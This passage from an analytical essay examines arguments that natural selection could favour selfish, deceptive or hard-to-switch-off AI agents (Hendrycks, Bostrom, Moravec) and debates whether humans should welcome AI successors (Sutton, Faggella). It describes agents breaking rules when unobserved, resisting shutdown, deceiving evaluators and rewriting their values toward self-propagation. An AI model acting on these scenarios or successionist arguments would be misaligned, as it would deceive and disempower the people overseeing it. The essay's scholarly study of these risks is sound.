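Moravec predicts that parasites will evolve too, in hardware and in software, and that many will start out as parts of larger beings. He had already written about computer viruses and Trojan horses (programs that get people to run them by appearing useful) in "Wildlife", a chapter of *Mind Children*. A software parasite that spreads at its host's expense is selfish in exactly Hendrycks's sense, and a Trojan horse spreads by deception, so neither selfish nor deceptive software was a new idea in 2023. Moravec expects such programs to be less common than Hendrycks does,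 and he places his parasites in an otherwise fairly honest economy.

His reason for optimism is an argument about selection. He supposes that an Ex divides its mind into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a "constitution" of basic principles. Only occasionally does it alter its constitution or adopt part of someone else's. Exes with effective constitutions slowly become more numerous, and those with very bad ones die out. This is the clearest case of natural selection in Moravec's account, and it acts on the principles that govern behaviour. He expects it to favour decency because Exes live a very long time and remember billions of individuals, so cheats would soon struggle to find anyone to deal with.

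Reputation works this way among people who deal with each other repeatedly and can find out who cheated. It works much less well if a cheat can change its name, copy itself or hide what it did, all of which are easier for software than for people. Moravec's Exes also change their form constantly, which would make them harder to track. Hendrycks starts from less reassuring assumptions and expects selection to reward deception fairly often.

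### Is an upload the same person?

Moravec's cheerfulness about robot successors depends partly on humans being able to join them. In *After Life* he writes that a very long life would be disappointing if people spent it staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. He argues that genetic engineering would not help enough, because protein is stable only in a narrow range of conditions and neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He proposes moving human minds into computers instead. In the best-known version, from *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of the brain, lets the conscious patient check that the simulation behaves like the original, removes that layer, and repeats this until the skull is empty.

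The obvious objection is that the patient dies and a copy wakes up believing it is the patient. Moravec replied that a person is a pattern and a process, not a particular piece of matter, and that our bodies replace most of their atoms during our lives. The slow procedure makes his reply more persuasive because there is no obvious moment when the patient dies.

The theory that continuing someone's pattern is enough to be that person is less persuasive once copying is possible. *The Age of Robots* suggests that voters might let an emigrant leave a copy on Earth, psychologically modified to prefer staying. Both versions would remember deciding to go, and each could claim to continue the pattern of the person who decided. Either they are two people and the theory is wrong, or they are one person who has both left Earth and stayed. Moravec was willing to accept such oddities, but a critic can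 reasonably see them as a reason to reject the theory.

None of this affects Hendrycks's argument, which does not involve uploading people into computers. Moravec's future should seem darker to anyone who rejects uploading, because the machines still take over and the people who thought they were joining them have died.

### Is computation enough for a mind?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children*, denied that any computer program could reproduce a human mind. His main argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of mechanical rules capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that cannot be proved from those rules. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human understanding cannot consist of following such rules.

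Turing had answered an earlier form of this argument in his 1951 talk. He said that the theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, and that nobody requires a mathematician to be infallible. His reply still seems good, because a mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that about their own reasoning.

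Moravec thought that consciousness grows out of simulation. A third-generation robot maintains a model of itself and its surroundings, and by running the model slightly ahead of real time, it can detect a mistake before making it. He called this "a kind of consciousness". This account explains how a robot might avoid falling downstairs, but a critic can accept all of it and still doubt that the robot feels anything.

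The literary scholar Katherine Hayles objected on different grounds in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), which opens with Moravec's robot surgeon. She asked how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind can be separated from its body. Information always exists in some physical form, she argued, and that form affects it. Moravec conceded part of this elsewhere, saying that an uploaded human would need at least a simulated body to stay sane. His research programme also fits her objection surprisingly well, since he had spent years arguing that machine intelligence should grow out of seeing and moving in the physical world.

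These objections matter a great deal to someone considering becoming a robot but little to Hendrycks's case, because the agents he describes can displace people without being conscious or resembling a human mind. A trading program can take a broker's job without feeling anything. Penrose's argument would weaken Hendrycks's case only if it also showed that computers cannot do most of the work people do to earn a living and defend themselves, and very little of that work involves recognising the truth of unprovable statements.

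### The word "evolution"

The complaint that Moravec uses "evolution" loosely is more serious for Hendrycks. Moravec applies the word to a ranking of robots by the animals they resemble, to ordinary engineering progress, and to the survival of some constitutions and not others. Only the last is clearly natural selection. He is also inconsistent about Darwin. In 1989 he expected culture to break free of its "limiting Darwinian roots", but by 1993 he said Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter".

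Hayles made a related criticism of artificial life, the field in which Moravec had published his takeover paper. She argued that researchers could claim computer programs were alive, and even natural, because the stories they told about the programs, as well as the science, were changing what "life", "nature" and "human" meant. One of her examples is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time. Tierra meets the Lewontin conditions, so it is fair to call the process evolution, but this does not by itself show that the programs are alive.

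*The Age of Robots* contains a decent reply on Moravec's behalf. Designers can make jumps that animals cannot. Radios kept their circuit design when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and bridges kept the arch when iron replaced stone, but no animal could suddenly adopt an iron skeleton. Still, designers see only a short way ahead, and prototypes reveal only short-term problems. Some designs will turn out to be disastrous for reasons nobody foresaw, and the survivors will found the next generation. On this account, intelligence produces the variants, but selection still determines which ones last. This is consistent with the Lewontin conditions, which do not require variation to be blind.

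Moravec says that Exes will propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", meaning that they mostly rebuild themselves and seldom leave offspring. Selection would have little effect on a few enormous, long-lived beings that foresee most conflicts and settle them by merging. What they became would depend largely on their own choices. The same doubt applies to AI controlled by a few companies that plan ahead. Hendrycks's argument requires many competing systems and many rounds of copying, with the rounds coming faster than the companies can notice and correct their mistakes.

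## From 2000: whether replacement by machines is progress or a loss

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an unsympathetic reader of Moravec's *Robot*, though he largely accepted its forecast. His essay for Wired magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), quotes the passage in which robots price humans out of existence and calls it "a textbook dystopia". Joy thought that by 2030 computers would be powerful enough to make Moravec's robots possible, and he was uneasy because his own work might be helping to build them.

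Joy's alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's forthcoming book quoted a long argument that humanity might drift into depending on machines until switching them off would amount to suicide. (Butler's professor had argued much the same in *Erewhon*.) Readers learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage.

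Joy's own argument is mostly about copying. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a molecule-sized machine might make more of itself, and a small group with the right knowledge could start the process. The copies could all be identical, so this doesn't require natural selection. But Joy also quotes Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, on artificial bacteria that could outcompete real ones and turn the living world to dust. Drexler writes that they "might be superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable."

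Joy also rejected the consolation Moravec offered. He thought people who downloaded themselves into machines would probably lose their humanity, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He asserted this more than he argued for it, and didn't address Moravec's view that a person is a pattern.

His remedy, relinquishment, was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which led to a treaty banning them in 1972. The model is awkward because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biological weapons also have no commercial market, whereas Joy admits that robots and engineered crops have a large one, so enforcing a ban would take inspections on an unprecedented scale.

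Brown and Duguid opened their reply to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when futurists promised a small nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a technology will arrive, but it is less helpful for judging whether Joy's machines would be dangerous if someone built them.

### Bostrom's uninhabited society

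In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued that evolution could keep increasing complexity and intelligence while eliminating everything we care about. He presented this as a possibility, without claiming it was likely. He was arguing against the view that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has so far produced ever more complex and intelligent beings.

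Bostrom describes two ways it could happen. Both assume that minds can run as software, either as uploaded humans or as AI, and so can multiply as fast as they can pay for computers.

In the first scenario, minds outsource their own abilities. A mind that is slow at arithmetic or negotiation buys a specialised module, much as a company hires an accountant. Minds that use standard formats can buy more modules, so they do better than minds that keep their peculiar ways of thinking. If this goes far enough, no complete minds remain, only modules trading with each other. Consciousness may depend on a kind of organisation that no longer gives a competitive advantage. If so, the society would be intelligent and productive but contain nobody whose welfare matters.

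In the second, the workers remain conscious but have no fun. Humour, play, friendship and art use resources. Suppose one group of agents reinvests everything it earns and doubles its wealth each year, while another spends a tenth of its earnings on hobbies and grows by 90%. If they start with equal wealth, the hobbyists own about 7% of the total after 50 years and 0.6% after a century. Hendrycks later argued that competition would push AI agents towards valuing only their own propagation, which he called fitness convergence.

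One theory of why evolution produced hobbies is that jokes, songs and dancing began as ways to show off, because only a healthy and clever animal can do them well. Bostrom replies that future minds might have easier ways to prove their quality, such as letting a trusted inspector examine them. Many people now use contraception and have far fewer children than they could raise, but this offers little reassurance about the future, because selection has had little time to respond and would work much faster on software.

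Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The hobbyists in the example have a shrinking share of the total but get richer every year, so being outcompeted in this sense does them little harm. They are seriously harmed if the others take what they have or bid up the price of what they need, as Moravec's robots do. Bostrom's worst outcomes therefore require weak property rights or a resource that everybody needs and nobody can make more of.

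### One authority over everyone

One remedy is to stop harmful variants from arising. Another is to change the incentives, for example by taxing agents that care only about growth and subsidising the rest. Bostrom argues that neither works if only some places adopt it, because a country that taxes its most competitive agents grows more slowly than one that doesn't and eventually has less influence.

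He concludes that if competition does favour agents we wouldn't value, only a "singleton" could reliably prevent that outcome. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the top, able to control the main features of its world and prevent any challenge to its position. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It would have to exist before the growth-obsessed agents became too powerful to tax.

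Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could solve the problem is weaker than it sounds, because he also counts a stable alliance of great powers as a singleton, and even a moral code that everyone accepts and enforces. Almost any arrangement that solved the problem for good would qualify, including Hendrycks's proposed AI Leviathan, if it worked.

A singleton still carries severe risks. Today a badly run country loses people and money to better-run ones, and sometimes loses wars to them. A singleton would have no rivals to lose to, and its subjects would have nowhere to go. In a later paper, *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom wrote, "If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." His argument therefore leaves us choosing between competition that might eliminate everything we value and an authority that might do the same on purpose, or make a mistake that nobody could undo. Which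 is worse depends on how intense the competition will be, which he doesn't claim to know.

### The case for welcoming successors

Some people still think we should be glad to be replaced. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that a larger group wants biological humans to give way to something else, but many in that group want to be transformed into the newcomers themselves. Moravec hoped to upload human minds, but he was also content for robots to inherit the world without us. In *Mind Children* he expected them to seek their own fortunes, as children do, while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because our descendants could remember almost everything about us.

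In a passage that Hendrycks quotes, Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and finds grandeur in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. But complexity is a poor measure of value, since Bostrom's society of modules would be more complex than ours even if it contained no one to enjoy it.

The physicist Max Tegmark heard Larry Page argue with Elon Musk about digital life. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free. Page also accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans over minds made of silicon. This accusation doesn't depend on evolution. If a digital mind can suffer and hope as we do, it is hard to see why the material it runs on should make it count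 for less. But this is a reason to treat such minds well, which we can do without giving them control of everything.

Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, is the most prominent defender of succession today. In September 2025 he gave the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable:

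1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step, that nobody can stop the process without a singleton, is also Bostrom's starting point. It is weaker than it looks, because governments with no shared view of how to run the world still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step is also doubtful as a general rule, since professors do not run most countries, but it becomes more plausible as the gap in intelligence grows. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen.

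Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He told Patel that people have tried to understand intelligence for thousands of years, so we should be proud to succeed. He also described four great stages of the universe: dust, stars, life, and now designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas he expects AIs to be designed by us and then by other AIs, perhaps with no copying at all.

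If he is right, natural selection would have less to act on, and "the next stage of evolution" would be a misleading name for what comes after us. But Sutton doesn't stick to this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about his new company, he says digital robots will be easy to copy, and we will copy a trained one and let it continue learning instead of starting over. Copying a trained robot is retention in Lewontin's sense, and robots that learn different things would supply variation.

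His tone varies as well. *Experience beats knowledge*, an article in the National University of Singapore's NUS News, reports him calling AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and its outcome an "unalloyed good". He was more measured with Patel, saying that succession could turn out well or badly. When one of the Sequoia interviewers asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, he said, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for them. These statements can fit together if humans lose control but still lead good lives. Joy worried about whether machines in control would keep providing for humans.

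Patel didn't dispute that succession was coming, but he questioned whether calling AIs our offspring should reassure anyone. He said that Nazis were human too, and that we would hesitate to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little control over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is "pretty bad". Patel replied that someone unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them.

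### Huxley's garden

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had already attacked the idea of welcoming whatever evolution brings. In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he complained that people hear "fittest" and think "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He added that a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", his name for the struggle for existence, not by imitating it.

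In an introduction he added the following year, Huxley compared civilisation to a garden. Instead of letting the plants compete, a gardener pulls up weeds, limits how many plants grow in each bed, and changes the conditions to suit the ones he wants. This is very close to Bostrom's remedy of changing what is rewarded. But Huxley doubted that anyone was wise enough to do the same with people by choosing who should breed. He thought that even a keen judge of character could not look at a hundred children and pick out the ones worth keeping.

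The philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that the gardener is part of nature too, so he is using one part of the cosmic process against another. That is true, but Huxley had said so himself, and his moral point still holds. We still have to decide which parts of nature to encourage, and finding out which would win does not settle that question.

### Hendrycks's reply to the successionists

Hendrycks takes Huxley's side in "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species", a short section of his 2023 paper. He suspects that many people who welcome AI successors confuse evolution with progress. As a counterexample, he suggests that evolution has strengthened racist and xenophobic tendencies in humans because it favours helping one's own kin, and that we need strong social norms to restrain them. He compares evolution to markets, which do much good but also produce fraud and monopolies without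 regulation.

He also argues that uncontrolled evolution would be bad for the AIs. They could end up in permanent arms races like those between predators and prey, and any AIs that can suffer might suffer a great deal. Kindness wouldn't protect them, because a selfish newcomer to a population of altruists exploits the rest and multiplies.

Hendrycks takes this last point from the biologist John Maynard Smith, whose best-known model helps show how much the point proves. Animals meet in pairs over food worth 2 points. Two "doves" share it and get 1 each. A "hawk" takes both points from a dove, but when two hawks meet they fight, and after injuries each loses 1 point on average. In a population of doves, a hawk gets 2 points while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. They stop spreading when they make up half the population, because hawks and doves then both average half a point.

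Everyone is now worse off than when they were all doves, which supports Hendrycks's claim that evolution needn't benefit those who evolve. But half of them are still doves, so selfishness needn't take over just because complete altruism is unstable. How many doves survive depends on how much harm fighting does.

Sutton himself partly supports Hendrycks's argument. He told Patel that future AIs may send out copies of themselves to learn and then absorb what the copies bring back, and he warned that this material could contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the mind absorbing it. Such a world might be very intelligent, but its inhabitants would have many reasons to worry.

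Finally, Hendrycks addresses people who are impatient to fill the universe with digital life. Even by their standards, he says, slowing down would at worst lose a few galaxies a year that could have been colonised, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If we lose four a year, a ten-year delay loses one in 500 million of them, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of ruining everything by more than that.

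This is a strong argument against someone who cares only about the very long run, provided the extra years make the outcome safer. But about 60 million people die each year, and a person who expects AI to cure most diseases may care more about them than about distant galaxies.

### Succession without the appeal to evolution

Hendrycks's reply refutes the claim that AI successors would be good because evolution is heading towards them. But successionists can drop that claim and argue instead that a mind's worth doesn't depend on what it is made of, that artificial minds might live and behave better than we do, and that every generation gives way to the next anyway. If such minds replaced us without wronging anyone, perhaps we should be pleased.

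Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises the writer Dan Faggella as claiming that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella doesn't think just any successor will do. In a conversation with Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), he discussed what makes a successor worthy, whether it matters if the AI is sentient, and which kinds of succession to avoid. He therefore accepts that a successor isn't good merely because it wins.

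Someone who wants a worthy successor has good reason to take the time to get it right, so Hendrycks's point about delay is no objection to this view. His point about conflict is more serious, because it gives a reason to doubt that competition would produce the successor Faggella wants. Bostrom's point about modules gives a stronger reason. If selection favours whatever spreads, conscious, happy and decent minds will take over only if those qualities help them spread, or if someone makes sure that they do.

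So anyone who hopes for a worthy successor probably needs something like a gardener. This is a particular problem for Sutton. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he told a conference in 2025 that calls to pause AI or align it with people's goals are calls for centralised control. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, although he admitted that humans are often bad at it. But Bostrom argues that agents that care only about growth tend to win under decentralised arrangements.

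Hendrycks says much less about whether a future run by happy, kind AIs would be bad if we could get it. He writes that he and most people find the successionists' views alarming, which is probably true but isn't an argument. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, comes closer to making one. She objects that even the optimistic visions leave humans little room to determine their own future. Someone building AI at a large laboratory told her that he could see no outcome except permanent human disempowerment, ideally under a benevolent machine. Her objection applies however benevolent the machine is, just as a competent adult can object to having even a kind guardian.

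Sutton may agree with part of this, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary. But his first premise is that no authority can impose a common plan on the world, and without such an authority it is unclear who would protect people who refuse the change. In Moravec's free market, people who refused to become machines could still lose their homes.

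## 2023: Hendrycks's argument step by step

Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition could weaken safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

Neither premise is alarming without the other. If selection produces selfishness but people control how AI develops, software can stay obedient even though animals such as lions are selfish. If selection dominates AI development but mostly favours usefulness, AI agents might become more useful without becoming selfish, as web browsers have. Hendrycks adds that the two could reinforce each other, since selfish AIs would try to take control from people, which would leave more of AI's development to selection.

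He illustrates this with a story in which companies give AI agents open-ended goals and a few restrictions. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes that nobody will notice. Its owner does better, competitors copy the design, and agents with weak restrictions spread.

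Hendrycks writes in the paper that selection "may be" a dominant force, but writes in lecture slides that it "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs". The paper's more cautious wording is easier to defend.

### How AI agents would meet the three conditions

Natural selection requires variation, so Hendrycks has to show that there will be many different AI agents. He thinks many systems improving gradually side by side is more likely than one system becoming all-powerful almost overnight, as some earlier writers imagined. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI and will adapt it to their needs. A mixed population is also harder to wipe out, which is why farmers plant several varieties of a crop.

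He also argues that groups make better decisions than individuals, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% with 101. AI systems trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain less from voting together. The argument from different customers is better because it needs no theorem. Humans might at first improve such groups by thinking differently, but Hendrycks doubts this would last, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not improve its decisions.

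Hendrycks's retention condition requires only that earlier AIs influence later ones in some way. Developers copy models, modify them and train new ones to imitate old ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. He argues that fast progress doesn't undermine retention, because it only means more generations per year.

That is enough to show that some selection will happen, but successors can retain more or less of their predecessors' traits. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) expects that advanced AIs may design successors that differ greatly from them within a single generation. If successors don't inherit an AI's advantage, it has little effect on the population.

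Hendrycks illustrates differential fitness with traits that could help an AI spread. They include welcome traits, such as accuracy and efficiency, and less welcome ones, such as seeking power or being hard to switch off. If one AI is easy to deactivate and another is built into a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to deactivate the first. In Time, Hendrycks concluded that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off".

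Hendrycks overstates this point when he claims that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition". Pacific salmon die after spawning but remain numerous. A company can likewise shut down every running copy of a program each night and start twice as many in the morning. Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that selfishness doesn't always involve self-preservation.

His historical evidence comes from games. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and taught itself by playing. It is far stronger than Deep Blue, but people can't inspect its reasoning in the same way. Hendrycks takes this as a sign that competition has been eroding safety. The example does show that developers will give up transparency for performance.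 But opacity spread as a side effect of a method that won, not because developers wanted it or selection favoured it directly.

### Human and AI fitness

Hendrycks then compares AIs with people. Microchips operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think during each second of a conversation. A person can maintain 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, but an AI might maintain millions. Programs also have much shorter generations than people and can copy themselves exactly, whereas a child inherits only half of each parent's genome.

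The 11-day figure is misleading because it compares the speed of individual parts of brains and computers. A brain runs billions of slow neurons at once, while a large language model needs billions of operations to produce one word. Chatbots write much faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster.

A bigger problem is that most of this comparison concerns ability, whereas fitness is about how far something propagates. Bacteria can divide every 20 minutes and evolve far faster than we do, but they haven't displaced us, mainly because they don't need the same things. Hendrycks's argument requires something that humans and AIs both depend on and that AIs could take from us.

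Work is his main candidate, and he treats automation as a sign that selection already favours AIs over humans. Horses are a worrying precedent. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars took over their work and people bred fewer of them. But horses had no savings or vote, and people controlled their breeding. People whom machines outcompete at every job would be in the same position only if they also lost their claim on what the machines produce, which is why Moravec put so much effort into pensions.

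### The Price equation, with numbers

Hendrycks says that the Price equation formally justifies the three conditions, but he neither writes it out nor applies it. For a trait z and number of copies w, it is:

Change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of transmission. It is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. If every copy is perfect, this term is zero.

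Suppose some AI agents break rules when nobody is watching them and others never do. Let z be 1 for the rule-breakers and 0 for the rest, so that the mean of z is the rule-breakers' share of the population. In this invented example, the rule-breakers start at 10% and leave 1.2 copies for every 1 that the others leave.

Mean w is then 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. The covariance is the mean of w × z minus the product of the means of w and z, or 0.12 − 0.102 = 0.018. Dividing by 1.02 gives about 0.0176, so the rule-breakers' share rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation and passes half in the 13th.

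If developers correct a share r of the rule-breakers' copies, turning them into rule-followers, the transmission term becomes negative. When r is 0.1, selection adds about 1.8 percentage points in the first generation and correction subtracts 1.2. Rule-breakers become more common until the two effects balance, when they make up 1 − 6r of the population, or 40%. They die out once r reaches 1/6.

| Generation | Rule-breakers, no correction | 10% of copies corrected | 20% of copies corrected |
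|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 16.7% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 24.3% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 37.6% | 0.9% |

The result also depends on whether developers correct or delete the rule-breaking copies they find. Correction limits rule-breaking more because a corrected copy competes with the remaining rule-breakers. If developers instead delete a tenth of the rule-breakers, the rule-breakers still leave 1.08 copies for every 1 left by the others. They exceed half of all copies in the 29th generation and then approach 100%.

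### Cowen's complaint

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had no model. Cowen couldn't see how a string of verbal arguments supported Hendrycks's estimate of a more than 80% probability of doom. He pointed out that biology and economics are full of suitable models.

Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. He doubted that many people want ruthless assistants. He also wanted models to assume that people can use contracts to give AIs good incentives, as they do with employees. In the textbook case, an agent who doesn't mind risk pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps the profits, and so has no reason to shirk.

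Both assumptions fit into the very small model above, because both affect the figure of 1.2. If customers often discover rule-breaking and dislike it, rule-breakers might leave only 0.9 copies for every 1 left by the others, and they would then disappear without any correction. Contracts could have the same effect if the AI cares about being paid and the owner can tell what he is paying for. The second condition is hard to meet here, because these agents break rules only when nobody is looking.

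So we can easily build a model in which Hendrycks is right or one in which he is wrong. If rule-breaking brings a 5% advantage, developers can cancel that advantage by correcting one copy in 21. If rule-breaking doubles the number of copies, they have to correct half. The Lewontin conditions hold in all these cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

Hendrycks expects agents with weaker restrictions to have an advantage because they have more options. This is a good reason, but more options are not always better. People may prefer an accountant who is unable to steal from them, and an insurer may charge less to cover an AI that cannot break the law.

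The illustration leaves other things unproved. It keeps r fixed, although rule-breakers that are harder to detect would be corrected less often, which is one reason deception matters so much to Hendrycks. It also doesn't specify the type of rule-breaking. If 40% of agents padded their expenses, that would be a nuisance, but far less serious than humanity losing control of its future.

### Experiments and a larger model

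Researchers have since begun to measure how such advantages arise. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 AI agents in a market for arithmetic. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

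One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy there rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. The other market charged one unit for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) that an agent produced, and did not penalise mistakes. An agent that used 300 tokens to work out each answer lost 200 units a round and went bankrupt in the sixth round. Accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10%, and the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

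The researchers also ran a version without selection, removing agents at random. Accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%, which could have been chance with only ten runs. This version estimates the transmission term of the Price equation. Rewording the instructions may have tended to make agents more careful, and selection in the token market was strong enough to push them the other way.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare these cheap, useless agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know how the market paid, so they couldn't have been scheming. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce bad behaviour without bad intentions. But the accuracy market supports Cowen just as well, since agents became very good at arithmetic once somebody checked their answers, which real customers do only sometimes.

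In simulations reported in *Evolving Deception* (2026), by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, agents that competed for contracts and revised their own strategies drifted towards deception, although honest strategies remained viable. This suggests that deception can give agents an advantage that selection could act on, but it doesn't demonstrate selection, because each agent was changing itself.

Harris has built a model closer to what Cowen asked for, in which AIs design their descendants and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Fitness need not rise, because each program might design a worse successor. But it approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which keeps copying itself unchanged. Under those conditions, if deceiving human evaluators also adds to an AI's fitness,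 evolution selects for deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. His model doesn't establish how much deception adds to fitness in practice, and it leaves out communication between AIs.

### Why kindness to humans might not pay

Animals are often altruistic, which seems to count against the first premise. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms that produce such behaviour and argues that they would not make AIs altruistic toward humans.

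**Reciprocity.** Animals and people help others who will repay them, or help in order to earn a good reputation. Hendrycks expects AIs to reciprocate with humans only while we have something to offer. We rarely cooperate with ravens, he says, because we get little from them in return.

Hendrycks's conclusion seems right if AI labour becomes cheap enough, though he doesn't say when that will be. Economists might object that the weaker party can still have something to trade. A surgeon employs a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because every hour she spends typing is an hour without surgery. But if she could copy herself for less than the secretary's wage, she would have the copy do the typing.

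**Kinship.** A gene for helping relatives can spread because they may carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that this happens when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for dying to save siblings spreads if each death saves more than two of them. Hendrycks reverses the rule, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness rather than smaller. His conclusion follows from the correct version, because if relatedness is close to zero, hardly any benefit is large enough.

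He adds that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we don't treat cows well. In Hamilton's rule, though, relatedness means how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the particular variant that causes the helping. A human doesn't carry an AI's program, so an AI that saves a human isn't saving a copy of that program. Overall similarity is irrelevant, so the cow comparison misapplies the rule, and so would the reply that language models inherited a great deal from us by learning from human writing.

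Group selection can favor cooperation because groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, as Darwin suggested of human tribes. For this to protect us, groups of humans and AIs would have to outperform groups of AIs alone. They easily do today, since AIs can't yet run a copper mine or a chip factory without people. Once AIs can, Hendrycks expects them to do better in groups of their own. Competition between groups also encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but are vicious to other troops.

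These mechanisms could make AIs kinder to each other and worse for us. But Hendrycks gives too little weight to the reason AIs are helpful today, which is that people copy the ones that help them. This resembles reciprocity, except that the AI doesn't need to expect a reward or even know it is getting one. The pressure to be helpful lasts as long as people decide which AIs to copy.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent AIs would be more moral. This would protect us only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, and the three are independent, the chance that all hold is about 34%. The second condition could fail because an AI that wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible might replace us with digital minds that need less room.

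### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks then supposes that some AIs can edit their own code, and with it their values. Some might change themselves to value their own propagation directly. Any AI that also valued beauty or friendship would be at a disadvantage, so competition would remove it, leaving only AIs that valued nothing but their own spread. This process would produce fitness convergence and lead to Bostrom's future without hobbies.

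Evolution on Earth hasn't worked this way. After billions of years of selection, people still want food, sex and status more than they want descendants. Hendrycks can reply that animals can't rewrite their desires. But it isn't clear why an AI that loves music would delete that love, since the result would be worse by its own standards.

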